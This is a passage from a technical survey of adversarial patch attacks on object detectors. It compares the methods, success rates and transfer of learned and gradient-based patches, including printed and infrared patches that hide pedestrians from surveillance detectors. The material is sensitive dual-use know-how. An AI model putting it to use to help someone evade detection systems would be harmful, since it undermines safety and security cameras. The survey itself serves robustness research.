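L_print measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. L_smooth grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels, which discourages patterns too noisy for a camera to pick up. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Thys and colleagues also tried replacing it with the class score for "person" and with the product of the two scores.

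They measured recall, the share of people that the detector still finds, at a threshold near 0.4. They treated the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the correct answers, so recall without a patch is 100% by definition.

| What the patch minimises | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 87.14% |
| Class score | 77.58% |
| Objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Objectness | 26.46% |

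The noise patch hides about 13% of the people just by covering part of them, and the objectness patch hides about 61 percentage points more. Minimising the class score is much less effective and tends to make the detector assign the person to another class. One of the patches trained on the product of both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Thys and colleagues expect such a patch to work less well on detectors without a teddy bear class. Minimising objectness avoids this problem because the score is not tied to any particular class, but only some detectors have such a score, and a black-box attacker rarely sees it.

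Most of the remaining failures occurred when the patch was away from the centre of the person's box, where training had always placed it.

### What changes for a learning agent

DPatch and the person patch both rely on gradients, and their positions are either random or set by a fixed rule. An agent that learns from queries could also choose the position, but an agent built for classifiers, like the one by Wei and colleagues, needs changes to its state, actions, reward and stopping rule to attack a detector.

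Wei and colleagues' agent takes only the clean photograph as input. On a detector, the state should also contain the current boxes, because they show which objects remain and which box has replaced a suppressed one. The number of boxes varies from query to query, but a network usually needs input of a fixed size. One solution is a grid in which each cell holds the highest score of any box centred there. In PatchBandit, MohajerAnsari and colleagues use a simpler description, with four numbers for each candidate position: its distance from the nearest object's box, its overlap with that box, how much the texture varies there, and whether it touches the image border. They take the objects' boxes from the dataset's labels. A real attacker wouldn't have those labels and would have to use the detector's output on the clean image instead.

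The action also changes. On a cropped face, "20 pixels below the top edge" usually means the forehead, but in a street scene the same coordinates could be sky or someone's shoes. The agent can instead choose a position and a scale relative to a box:

```
x     =  x_box + u × width
y     =  y_box + v × height
side  =  k × √(width × height)
```

If a person's box is 80 pixels wide and 200 high, with its top left corner at (100, 50), the action u = 0.5, v = 0.4, k = 0.35 centres a 44-pixel-wide patch at (140, 130), on the upper body. For a second person half as tall and half as wide, the same action gives a 22-pixel-wide patch at the same place on the body, so what the agent learns from one person can help with the next.

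If there are several objects, the agent has to decide which ones to cover or find one place that affects them all. If the attack places one patch at a time, as PatchAttack does, the agent can see which boxes are left after each patch. A single large object may also need several patches, because no one place on it is visible from every side. Hoory and colleagues therefore put several screens on a car and switched the patterns as the camera moved.

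The reward depends on the goal, and some goals give the agent much less to learn from. An agent trying to hide an object can see the object's score from the start and learn from even a small drop. But if the goal is to make the detector report an object that isn't there, the agent starts with no box to score. If the detector returns only boxes that score above 0.5, every failed patch earns a reward of zero, and the agent has as little to learn from as one that attacks a classifier and sees only labels. The attacker could start with part of a real photograph of the chosen class, as Chen and colleagues do on classifiers, but the detector would hardly be wrong to detect the object in that photograph.

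An attack on a classifier can stop when the label changes, but an agent attacking a detector has to check that no box near the object still scores above the detection threshold for the object's class. Patch B in the stop sign example left scores of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.42, so it hides the sign at a threshold of 0.5 but not at the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold needs a margin, so PatchBandit continues until the class's highest score is 0.10 or less. The agent can't measure that margin if the detector returns no boxes with scores below 0.5.

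### Three measures, three winners

Papers on detectors measure an attack's success by mAP, by the share of objects missed, or by the share of images on which the attack reached its goal. These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a test set has four images, each with one stop sign and four cars, and the detector finds all 20 objects perfectly without a patch. The attacker wants to hide the signs. Attack A hides every sign and no cars. Attack B hides half the cars in each image and no signs. Attack C hides nothing but adds three false boxes for every real object, each with that object's class label and a higher score than the correct boxes.

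| | mAP | Missed objects | Images with the sign hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Attack B | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Attack C | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Each measure ranks a different attack first. Attack C is the strongest by mAP, although the detector still finds every sign and every car. The detector ranks its correct boxes below all the false ones, so precision never rises above one in four. Attack B makes the detector miss the most objects, but none of them are signs. Only attack A does what the attacker wanted, and its mAP is unremarkable because mAP gives the four signs together the same weight as the 16 cars.

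The results for DPatch's "bike" patch show a similar effect in practice. Average precision fell to 0.03% for bicycles but no lower than 8.68% for any other class, probably because the detector reported a false bicycle in nearly every image and ranked many of these above the real ones. The 0.03% therefore doesn't show how many real bicycles the detector missed.

Very low mAP can also be misleading. In DPatch's untargeted attack on YOLO, seven of the 20 classes scored exactly 9.1%. The VOC 2007 benchmark averages precision at 11 levels of recall, so a class can score one eleventh, or 9.1%, from a single correct box at the top of its ranking. YOLO may have found almost nothing in these seven classes, even though they account for nearly all of the 3.4% mAP that remained after the attack.

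The confidence threshold affects all three measures. In Lee and Kolter's tests, raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 lowered the detector's mAP on unpatched images from 55.4% to 40.9%, a drop almost as large as the one DPatch caused at the lower threshold. An mAP measured at 0.001 includes thousands of low-confidence boxes that a camera system would never act on.

Whether an attack succeeds on an image depends on what the study counts as a detection. In a small test, MohajerAnsari and colleagues held a printed patch to a bottle, and YOLOv5 still reported a bottle with 81% confidence but put the box in the wrong place. The attack failed if judged only by the highest score for the bottle class, but it succeeded if a detection must also overlap enough with the real bottle.

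## What have learned attacks on object detectors achieved?

PatchBandit, by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, makes many of the changes needed to attack a detector. Using only the detector's scores, it tries to hide objects by lowering the highest remaining score for the object's class. In 2026 they tested it on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and YOLOS, a 2021 detector built on a vision transformer.

### Choosing a position by Thompson sampling

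PatchBandit picks the patch's position from a grid of candidates. A bandit algorithm has to balance using positions that have worked against trying others that may be better. Thompson sampling does this with a probability distribution over how well each position works. It draws a possible value for each position from the distribution and picks the position with the highest value. Positions with uncertain results still get tried because some of their draws are high.

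PatchBandit uses the contextual version, which describes each position by the four numbers introduced earlier, such as its overlap with the object's box. A trial at one position then also changes the estimates for similar positions. In the usual form of the method, the prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers. This example has one number, the overlap, and invented values:

```
predicted drop in confidence  =  w × overlap
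```

Before the first trial, the weight w follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Position A has an overlap of 0.8 and position B an overlap of 0.1. The attack draws w = 0.5, which predicts a drop of 0.40 at A and 0.05 at B, so it puts the patch at A. A negative draw would have put the patch at B, so each position had a 50% chance of being chosen before the draw.

Suppose the patch at A lowers the confidence by 0.4, and the attacker assumes that such measurements have a noise variance of 0.25. The update is

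```
1 / new variance  =  1/1 + 0.8² / 0.25          =  3.56
new mean          =  (0.8 × 0.4 / 0.25) / 3.56  =  0.36
```

The new variance is 0.28, so the standard deviation is 0.53. About 75% of draws from this curve are positive, so the chance of choosing A over B has risen from 50% to about 75%. It has risen by the same amount for every other pair of positions with different overlaps, even though the attack hasn't tried any of them. With four numbers per position, w becomes a list of four weights and the variance becomes a 4 × 4 matrix, but the method is the same.

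The attack then uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to improve the pixels at the chosen position. If the score does not fall for a set number of rounds, the attack enlarges the patch.

### Results on three detectors

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared the growing patch with patches fixed at 160 and 80 pixels per side, which cover 14.8% and 3.7% of the image. Each cell gives the success rate under their strict rule, followed by the median number of queries.

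| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 77.5% (49) | 89.7% (8) | 59.1% (290) |
| Fixed, 160 pixels | 71.1% (6) | 79.6% (5) | 55.4% (35) |
| Fixed, 80 pixels | 48.2% (20) | 66.2% (5) | 36.0% (200) |

The growing patch had a median area of 8.3% of the image on YOLOv5 and YOLOS but only 0.9% on Faster R-CNN. On a 416 × 416 image, these are squares with sides of 120 and 40 pixels.

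Growing the patch produces the highest success rate on every detector, but size can't be the whole reason. A 160-pixel patch could reproduce any smaller one by copying the original picture around it, so it should succeed at least as often if the search is equally thorough. Yet on Faster R-CNN, its success rate was 10 percentage points lower than that of grown patches whose median area was one sixteenth as large. The growing attack probably searches for longer or tries more positions.

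Attacks with the large fixed patch use a median of only five or six queries on the two convolutional detectors. NES uses two queries per noise pattern, so six queries can test at most three patterns, which is far too few to optimise thousands of colour values. Much of the patch's effect therefore probably comes from covering the object or from an initial pattern that already disturbs the detector.

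The bandit's position features don't explain the success either. A variant without these features, which therefore doesn't need the dataset's labelled boxes, reached 78.9% on YOLOv5, slightly more than the full attack. This makes PatchBandit more realistic as an attack but weakens the case for its contextual placement. Another variant, "stealth", reached 78.4% on YOLOv5, 89.0% on Faster R-CNN and 60.2% on YOLOS. All these results are within 1.5 points of the full attack's, too close to rank the variants without repeated runs.

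### Two puzzling columns

The paper gives two query figures for YOLOv5, 49 and 1,079, which can be partly checked using its efficiency cost, the product of median queries and median area. For the stealth variant on YOLOv5, the results list 1,035 queries, an area of 8.32% and a cost of 6.367. Dividing the cost by the area gives a median of about 77 queries, not 1,035. The same calculation gives about 11 queries for Faster R-CNN, where the results list 188, and 297 for YOLOS, which matches the listed figure.

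The list therefore seems to mix two kinds of figure. The larger ones may be averages, which a few very long runs can raise far above the median. If so, attacking many images on YOLOv5 would take about 1,000 queries per image on average, even though half the attacks finish within 49.

In another test, letting the patch grow after fewer stalled rounds cut the listed queries from 1,079 to 529 and hardly changed the success rate (77.7%) or the median area. About half the queries in the standard setting therefore go to extra stalled rounds before the patch grows. Speeding up the query schedule instead saved only 176 queries and lowered the success rate to 69.8%.

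The "drop" column is harder to interpret, because its values fall as success rises. On YOLOv5 it is 0.452 for the growing patch, 0.585 for the large fixed patch and 0.810 for the small one, which succeeds least often. On Faster R-CNN, the growing patch has a value of 0.075 and a success rate of 89.7%. That value can't be the average drop in confidence, because each success requires confidence to fall by at least 0.25. Even if confidence had risen from 0 to 1 in every failed attack, the average drop would be at least 0.897 × 0.25 − 0.103 = 0.121.

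The reported 0.810 isn't the average remaining confidence either. The small fixed patch succeeded on 48.2% of YOLOv5 images, leaving a confidence of at most 0.10 on each. Even if all the other images kept the maximum confidence of 1, the average would be only 0.57. The 0.810 could be the average for failed attacks alone, but then the column is mislabeled. The success rates are safer to use than this column.

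### Four photographs of a bottle

In a small physical test, MohajerAnsari and colleagues used a computer to design a patch for one bottle, then printed the patch and photographed it four times. Without the patch, YOLOv5 detected the bottle with more than 90% confidence.

| Bottle | Distance and angle | Highest-scoring prediction with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cm, frontal | Chair, 59% |
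| Original | 50 cm, tilted by 10° | TV monitor, 35% |
| New bottle 1 | 54 cm, frontal | Bottle, 41%, wrong box |
| New bottle 2 | 54 cm, frontal | Bottle, 81%, wrong box |

Under the strict rule from the digital tests, both attacks on new bottles fail, because the bottle class keeps a confidence far above 10%. The first two attacks may have succeeded, but the table gives only the top prediction, not the bottle's remaining score. The comparison is with clean photographs, so it doesn't show whether any square held in front of a bottle would have the same effect as the printed pattern. The four pictures, taken at about half a metre, show that the patch can disturb YOLOv5 after printing, but not how often.

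### Changing a traffic sign's label

Wei and colleagues applied their face recognition attack to traffic signs, with a different goal. They attacked NanoDet, a detector light enough to run on a phone, using YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 as surrogates. The images came from a Chinese dataset with varied weather and light. The patch measured 30 × 15 pixels and had to stay inside the box the detector drew around the sign in the clean image.

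Untargeted attacks succeeded 68.57% of the time, while targeted attacks succeeded 45.62% of the time. They took an average of 36 and 45 queries, respectively. NanoDet still detected the signs but misclassified them, for example labelling a "no U-turn" sign "give way" and a "keep right" sign "no parking".

An agent designed for classifiers can change the sign's label more easily than it can hide the sign, because it can focus on the class score, much as it does with a face. The success rates and query counts are also within the range of the face recognition results, which supports the claim that the method generalises to a second task.

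The test was purely digital, and the paper doesn't give the number of test signs or the share of each sign that the patch covers. A 30 × 15 pixel patch covers 12.5% of a 60 × 60 pixel sign but half of a 30 × 30 pixel one. Without the sign sizes or a plain patch for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 68.57% comes from the optimised pattern.

### An agent that paints heat patterns

RLP, a 2024 attack on infrared pedestrian detectors, makes fuller use of reinforcement learning. Infrared images have no colours, so the patch consists of plain grey blocks. In a physical test, these correspond to materials that give off different amounts of heat. The agent starts in one cell of a small grid on the person's body. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right and paints the new cell in one of two greys, giving it eight possible actions. Painted cells stay painted, so the patch always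 forms a connected shape.

The reward is the amount by which the latest block lowers the detector's confidence in the person. Suppose the confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.80, then up to 0.85, then down to 0.45. The three rewards are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.40, and their sum, 0.45, equals the total drop. A block that doesn't lower the confidence itself can still be worth painting if it makes a large drop possible later. The task is therefore a sequence of decisions, whereas the agent of Wei and colleagues gets its full reward after a single action. RLP uses a deep Q-network, as RLAB does, and penalises steps outside the grid.

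The grid has 5 × 5 cells, and each cell can be unpainted, dark or slightly lighter. This would allow 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, patterns if the blocks didn't have to be connected. RLP's agent was trained on 1,192 people in 877 images and tested on 618 people in 378 others. It therefore applies what it learned to new images, unlike the agents that start again on every photograph.

The attack targeted a small version of YOLOv5 that the team had retrained on infrared images. The model's average precision for people fell from 95.7% to 45.4%, and its confidence fell below 0.5 for 68.3% of the people it had detected. PatchBandit's threshold for success is much stricter, at 0.10 or less, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

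RLP includes a control that most of the other studies lack, in which the whole grid area was covered in the darkest grey. Average precision fell only to 73.9%, and the success rate was 33.0%. The learned pattern covers no more of the body but hides twice as many people, and it also did better than random arrangements of blocks. This is good evidence that the agent learned a useful pattern rather than simply covering as much as possible.

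In the physical test, people carried a 40 × 40 cm version at distances of 1 to 10 metres. The detector missed 75.8% of them indoors and 79.6% outdoors, but it could still detect people carrying a fully covered square. The 112 test images were frames taken every two seconds from three videos, so many of them show nearly the same scene. The attack also weakened when the camera's angle changed. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), this is a main drawback of patches in general, which work only when they face the camera.

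### Patches from an image generator

All these patches look artificial, and a person might notice them even if a detector is fooled. One alternative is to let an image generator make the patch. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces pictures while a second tries to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, the first network G can turn a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into a fairly realistic picture. An attacker can then search for a good list instead of good pixels:

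```
patch  =  G(z)
```

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* describes a 2021 white-box attack in which Hu and colleagues used an image generator to make a patch against person detectors. The attack passes the gradient of the detector's score back through the detector and the generator to the generator's input, z. Each step changes z so that the next picture hides people better. According to the survey, patterns that resemble objects survive a camera's distortions better and attract less attention.

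BBNP, the attack in *Patch of Invisibility*, does the same without gradients. It uses NES to search over a latent vector of 120 numbers, which the GAN BigGAN turns into a patch of 128 × 128 pixels, instead of searching over the patch's 49,152 colour values. Its loss combines the detector's scores for people with a penalty on abrupt colour changes and a term that keeps the patch recognisable to an ordinary classifier.

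*Patch of Invisibility* minimises objectness multiplied by the probability of "person". Thys and colleagues had found objectness alone much more effective against YOLOv2, but *Patch of Invisibility* reports the opposite, so the best score to minimise may depend on the detector or the search method.

### Does the generator or the search do the work?

*Patch of Invisibility* comes close to a controlled comparison, which most learned attacks on classifiers lack. It ran random search and NES, each with and without the generator, and gave every black-box attack a budget of 110,000 queries. The table gives average precision for people on a standard pedestrian dataset, where lower is better for the attacker. L-DETR is a version of the transformer detector DETR.

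| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 93.0% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Random search over pixels | 79.6% | 73.6% | 88.7% |
| NES over pixels | 77.9% | 71.8% | 87.7% |
| Random search with the generator | 67.1% | 53.5% | 87.0% |
| NES with the generator (BBNP) | 16.3% | 28.6% | 57.3% |
| *Sparse-RS* | 47.1% | 63.0% | 82.2% |
| Hu and colleagues (gradients) | 14.5% | 36.1% | 86.6% |
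| Thys and colleagues (gradients) | 11.3% | 25.6% | 85.9% |

NES hardly improves on random search when it adjusts pixels directly. With the generator, it leaves average precision 25 to 51 points lower. This drop depends on both the generator and the search, because NES works well only when there are few numbers to adjust.

The reason is how accurately the gradient can be estimated. With n random directions in d dimensions, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is at best about √(n/(n + d)), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. BBNP tests up to 110 directions per round. With 120 numbers to optimize, the cosine is at best about 0.69, so each step goes roughly the right way. With 49,152 pixel values, it is at best about 0.05, so the steps are almost random.

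BBNP's figures are the best of eight settings for each detector, which makes the attack look stronger than it typically is. On L-DETR the eight results range from 57.3% to 77.7%. But even its worst setting beat every competing black-box attack on all five detectors in the study, so its advantage over them doesn't depend on choosing the best setting.

The comparison with gradient attacks is weaker. On YOLOv5s and on the detector SSD-L, BBNP beat only one of the two, although *Patch of Invisibility* claims it beat both. Thys and colleagues' patch did better than BBNP on YOLOv5s, and Hu and colleagues' did better on SSD-L, by 1.3 points. On L-DETR, a transformer, BBNP beat both by nearly 30 points. An attacker with gradients has more information, so the two older attacks, which ran with their default settings, were probably poorly suited to this kind of model.

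A patch made for one detector often worked on others. BBNP's patch for L-DETR left an average precision of 57.3% on L-DETR itself but only 44% to 46% on the three YOLO detectors, so L-DETR seems hard to fool even with a patch made for it. The rival Square Attack reduced Tiny-YOLOv3 to 32.5% with a patch made for YOLOv5s, but only to 43.9% with a patch made for Tiny-YOLOv3. A patch made for the target should not do 11 points worse than one made for another model. Chance therefore probably has a large effect on single runs, and small differences in these transfer results mean little.

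The study also asked 40 people to rate how natural nine patches looked, three from each method. On a scale of 0 to 100, BBNP's patches averaged 72, Hu and colleagues' 60 and Thys and colleagues' about 14. Patches from a generator clearly look more natural than unrestricted ones, but the order of the two generator methods is less certain because Hu and colleagues' three patches scored 25, 54 and 100. *Patch of Invisibility* tests the BBNP patches only digitally and leaves physical tests to future work.

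### One patch for everyone or one for each image

BBNP's budget of 110,000 queries isn't directly comparable to PatchBandit's median of 49, because PatchBandit makes a new patch for each image. BBNP makes one universal patch and uses it on everyone with no further queries.

BBNP and PatchBandit also count queries differently. BBNP's 110,000 queries come from testing 110 candidate patches in each of 1,000 rounds, but it scores each candidate on a whole set of training photographs to measure how well it works in general. If the set had 100 photographs, the detector would have to process 11 million images. PatchBandit, which attacks each image separately, may average 1,079 queries per image. At that rate, it would use 11 million queries on about 10,000 images, so BBNP's universal patch would save queries only for an attacker with more images than that.

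Even this calculation leaves out that one task is harder than the other. A patch for one image can exploit that image's background, lighting and pose, while a universal patch has to work on people it has never been tested on. An attacker can also print a universal patch before anyone walks past the camera, whereas PatchBandit's digital attack needs the image first. A fair comparison would test both attacks on the same fixed set of new images, use the same success rule, and count every image the detector processed, including those used in training.

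### From GANs to diffusion models

GANs can suffer from mode collapse, where they produce only a few kinds of picture. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, suffer less from this. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, used a diffusion model trained on natural images to make patches against detectors, and believe they were the first to do so. They report better and more natural pictures than earlier methods, but describe the attack performance only as "acceptable".

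*Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) compresses images with an autoencoder, a network that turns a picture into a smaller representation and back. The diffusion model works in this smaller space, which reduces the computation. The main claim is again that the patches look more natural. A natural look doesn't make the detector easier to fool, but it may matter more than a few points of average precision to a person who wants to avoid attention.

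### Newer detectors and newer agents

PatchBandit and BBNP were both least effective against a transformer. PatchBandit succeeded least often on YOLOS, and BBNP left L-DETR with more than half its average precision. But *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) describes AFOG, an attack designed for such models, which reduced the mAP of twelve detection transformers by a factor of up to 37.79. According to the same paper, attacks made on convolutional surrogates do poorly against transformers. AFOG perturbs the image instead of adding a patch, so its results don't establish how well a patch could do, but they suggest that part of the apparent resistance comes from using attacks that don't fit the model.

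Attacks on more recent convolutional detectors also tend to use gradients. Examples include the 2026 experiments that alternated between attacking and retraining YOLOv10, and *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), which uses YOLOv8x to generate its altered images. The 2024 attack adds small changes to selected regions until the objects disappear or the distortion reaches a limit. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% on one standard dataset and 98% on another.

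*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patches on volunteers in view of a surveillance system. It reports a complete failure to detect the wearers and high attack success rates at different distances and angles. This is a stronger claim than RLP's physical results support for infrared, but the two tests can't be ranked without a common threshold and set of scenes.

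The stepwise procedure used on YOLOv8x resembles RLAB, which adds noise to an image until a classifier misclassifies it. Sarkar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their approach was general enough for targets other than image classifiers. In 2025, Sarkar and colleagues named signals, 3D images and satellite images as further uses, but these are still classification tasks, and both papers report experiments only on classifiers. A detector version would also have to test many more squares for sensitivity, because a 416 × 416 image contains 43,264 squares of 2 × 2 pixels, compared with 12,544 in the classifier's image. However, testing each square could measure its effect on every object in the scene at once.

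*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, a more recent agent that could need fewer queries because it learns more from each one than a REINFORCE agent does. RIBA stores every altered image with its reward and uses this record to train a small network, the critic, to predict rewards. A second part, the actor, improves the next perturbation by following the critic's gradient. For each query to the target, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times.

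On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, RIBA needed a median of 50 queries, against 67 for Square Attack, a form of random search. This is a fairer test of learning than most comparisons of patch attacks because neither method uses surrogates or earlier training. However, Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA's settings on the same model. With nearly the same settings, RIBA's median query count was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's on a vision transformer, but its average was slightly worse on Inception-v3.

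RIBA makes small changes to the whole image and was tested only on classifiers. To hide an object from a detector, it would need a different reward, such as the drop in the detector's highest score for that object.

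## Do patches made against classifiers work on object detectors?

A patch transfers if it works on a model it was not made against. Papers sometimes claim transfer on weaker evidence, so it matters what the attacker reuses.

| What the attacker reuses | What happens on the new model | Access needed to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The finished patch | The attacker pastes in the same pixels | None |
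| The method | A new search produces a new patch | As much as before |
| The trained agent | The agent makes a new patch using what it learned on the old model | Some queries, but fewer if the reuse helps |

There is good evidence that an attack method can be reused on other models. Yang and colleagues reran PatchAttack on four classifiers with one texture dictionary and got similar results on each. Wei and colleagues reran their face attack on the detector NanoDet, with other detectors as surrogates. These results don't show that a patch made for a classifier would fool a detector.

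There is much less evidence for reusing an agent. PatchAttack discards its agents after each photograph, so none are left to reuse. The closest result is for the position network of Wei, Ruan and colleagues, which isn't a reinforcement learning agent. After training on FaceNet, it did poorly on two other face models until the attackers added queries. An agent trained on a classifier would also need a new input and reward before it could attack a detector.

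That leaves the finished patch.

### One label or many boxes

A patch made against a classifier might work on a detector because the two often share a backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Developers commonly take a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, add layers that predict boxes, and continue training. A pattern that strongly activates "toaster" features in the classifier may therefore activate similar features in the detector, although the extra training changes those features somewhat.

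Even if a patch fools a detector's backbone as badly as a classifier's, it could fail to hide other objects. Suppose a photograph shows a banana next to a toaster patch. The classifier gives "banana" a raw score of 6 and "toaster" a raw score of 9, which a softmax over these two classes turns into 5% and 95%. The classifier can give only one answer, so it outputs "toaster". A detector might report a toaster at the patch with a score of 0.99 and still report the banana at 0.97. The boxes don't overlap, so non-maximum suppression keeps both.

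Lee and Kolter make the same point about the original toaster patch. Distance alone doesn't protect the banana, since their own patch suppresses objects it doesn't touch, but they optimised that patch on a detector to do this. A patch on top of the banana might have more effect, because it would cover some of the features that the banana's box depends on.

### Flattening a classifier's features

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, directly tested whether attacks made against classifiers also work on detectors, but they altered the whole image instead of using a patch. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

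The attack ignores the classifier's answer. It takes the feature values at one of the middle layers, measures their standard deviation, and uses the gradient to change the image so that this number falls. Here is a made-up example with four features, in which the "dog" score simply copies the second feature and the "cat" score copies the third:

```
                      features         st. dev.   dog   cat
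clean image        1   9   2    0        4.1       9    2
partly flattened   2   6   2.5  1.5      2.0       6    2.5
fully flattened    3   3   3    3        0         3    3
```

As the features become more alike, the evidence for a dog disappears. More generally, Lu and colleagues show that with a linear output layer, flattening the features this way lowers a score whenever large weights coincide with large features, as they normally do for an object the network has recognised. The attacker doesn't need a label or a classification loss, so the same altered image might also disturb a network that uses similar features for another task.

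With VGG16 as the source model, the attack was most effective when it flattened the features of a middle layer. Lu and colleagues infer that the limit on pixel changes prevents much flattening in the early layers, and that features near the output already vary too little to be flattened much further.

Their main results, on the COCO and VOC datasets, include no scores for clean images, so they don't show how far accuracy fell. A further test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs shows the drop. It treats each detector's output on the clean image as correct, so the clean score is 100%. Each cell gives the remaining mAP after dispersion reduction, then after projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that increases the classifier's own loss. Both attacks ran for 100 steps.

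| Target detector | Made on VGG16 | Made on Inception-v3 | Made on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% / 18.7% | 21.1% / 33.3% | 21.0% / 27.2% |
| RetinaNet | 3.6% / 7.0% | 8.6% / 16.4% | 6.2% / 13.4% |
| SSD | 4.1% / 7.7% | 9.4% / 16.2% | 4.8% / 13.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.2% / 2.8% | 4.5% / 14.1% | 1.3% / 5.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.5% / 3.3% | 5.3% / 14.7% | 1.6% / 6.1% |

Attacks can therefore transfer from classifiers to detectors, even without a special method. Ordinary PGD leaves an average of 13.3%, against 7.4% for dispersion reduction. Lu and colleagues report that dispersion reduction beats its best rival by 3.8 points, but the rival's average of 11.2% mixes runs of 20 and 100 steps. At 100 steps, the best rivals average 9.5%, so the lead is about two points.

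The classifier doesn't seem to have to match the detector's backbone closely either. RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN all use ResNet-50 here, yet images made on VGG16 degrade their performance about as much as images made on the related ResNet-152. YOLOv3, which uses DarkNet-53 as its backbone, is affected least.

None of this means that a patch would transfer. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 16 levels gives an L2 distance of about 24, close to the 27 of the solid 3% patch discussed earlier. But the whole-image attack alters the features under every object, while a patch mainly alters those near it.

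### The toaster patch on Faster R-CNN

There appear to be few direct tests with patches. *DPatch* shows one example, in which Faster R-CNN still recognises all the objects in a picture containing Brown and colleagues' toaster patch. The paper says such patches also fail on YOLO, but gives no mAP or success rate for either detector. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* also says classifier patches usually fail on detectors, but it cites *DPatch* for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

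The example matches what Brown and colleagues had expected and fits the banana example above, but it's a weak test. The 20 VOC classes used in the paper's main experiments don't include toasters, so if the detector in the example had the same training, it couldn't have reported one no matter how much the patch disturbed its features. The example also doesn't show what would happen with a patch on top of an object, or with one optimised to lower the correct class's score instead of raising the score for "toaster".

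### Even other classifiers are hard to fool

Patches made against one classifier often fail against others, so they are even less likely to work on a detector. Yang et al. used the white-box method of Brown et al. to make a patch against VGG19 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then pasted the patches into images for four other classifiers, with each patch covering 8.95% of the image.

| Classifier | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy with a VGG19 patch | Targeted success |
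|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (source) | – | 0.2% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.1% | 57.8% | 1.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 0.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8% | 56.0% | 0.1% |

Targeted success drops to almost zero, and accuracy falls by 10 to 16 points. Some of that fall probably comes from the patch covering 9% of the picture, but the test didn't include a plain square for comparison, so it can't show how much. Training on more source networks may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues interpret Brown and colleagues' results as showing that patches trained on four networks still seldom fool a fifth network if they cover less than 10% of the image.

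PatchAttack could query each new classifier thousands of times, while the VGG19 patches had to work without any queries, so the table doesn't prove that Yang and colleagues' texture dictionary is better designed, as they believe. A fairer test would paste finished textured patches made against one classifier into images for another.

### From one detector to another

*DPatch* reports that patches transfer almost perfectly between detectors. A patch made on YOLO cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 1.72%, while patches made on Faster R-CNN itself cut it to 0.98% or 2.90%. A patch made on Faster R-CNN cut YOLO's mAP from 65.7% to 0.02%, lower than the 1.85% reached by a targeted patch made on YOLO.

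Suspiciously, a patch worked better on an unfamiliar model than a patch made for that model, probably because DPatch uses impossible pixel values, which might disrupt almost any network. Strangely, changing the training data weakened the attack more than changing the detector. Patches made using COCO left detectors trained on VOC with a mean average precision of 28.00% (Faster R-CNN) and 24.34% (YOLO).

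Patches with real colours transfer less well. The patches that Hoory and colleagues displayed on a car hid it from YOLOv2 in up to 90% of video frames, but their success rate on YOLOv3 was only 10.5% to 13.8%, depending on the loss. They transferred well to YOLOv3 from some angles but poorly from the side. They didn't transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN at all.

In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran a more systematic test. They made patches to hide people from each of eight detectors and tried every patch on the other seven, comparing their own method, T-SEA, with that of Thys and colleagues. The table gives the remaining mAP on 288 test photographs, again relative to each detector's clean output.

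| Source detector | Thys and colleagues' method: source / average of the others | T-SEA: source / average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7% / 36.5% | 1.7% / 9.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.9% / 57.2% | 5.8% / 40.3% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 1.4% / 61.8% | 0.5% / 47.9% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.7% / 36.2% | 4.2% / 14.2% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.5% / 55.9% | 4.1% / 42.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4% / 48.3% | 1.4% / 19.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.6% / 26.8% | 3.1% / 10.9% |
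| SSD | 15.1% / 51.6% | 5.1% / 19.3% |

A plain grey square of the same size leaves an average of 74%, so part of the apparent transfer comes from just covering people up. With the grey square's effect subtracted, patches made with the older method keep about 44% of their effect on unfamiliar detectors, and T-SEA patches keep about 69%.

The detector used to make a patch matters as much as the method. T-SEA patches made on YOLOv3-tiny leave the other detectors with 47.9%, while patches made on Faster R-CNN with the older method leave them with only 26.8%.

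### Training a patch like a model

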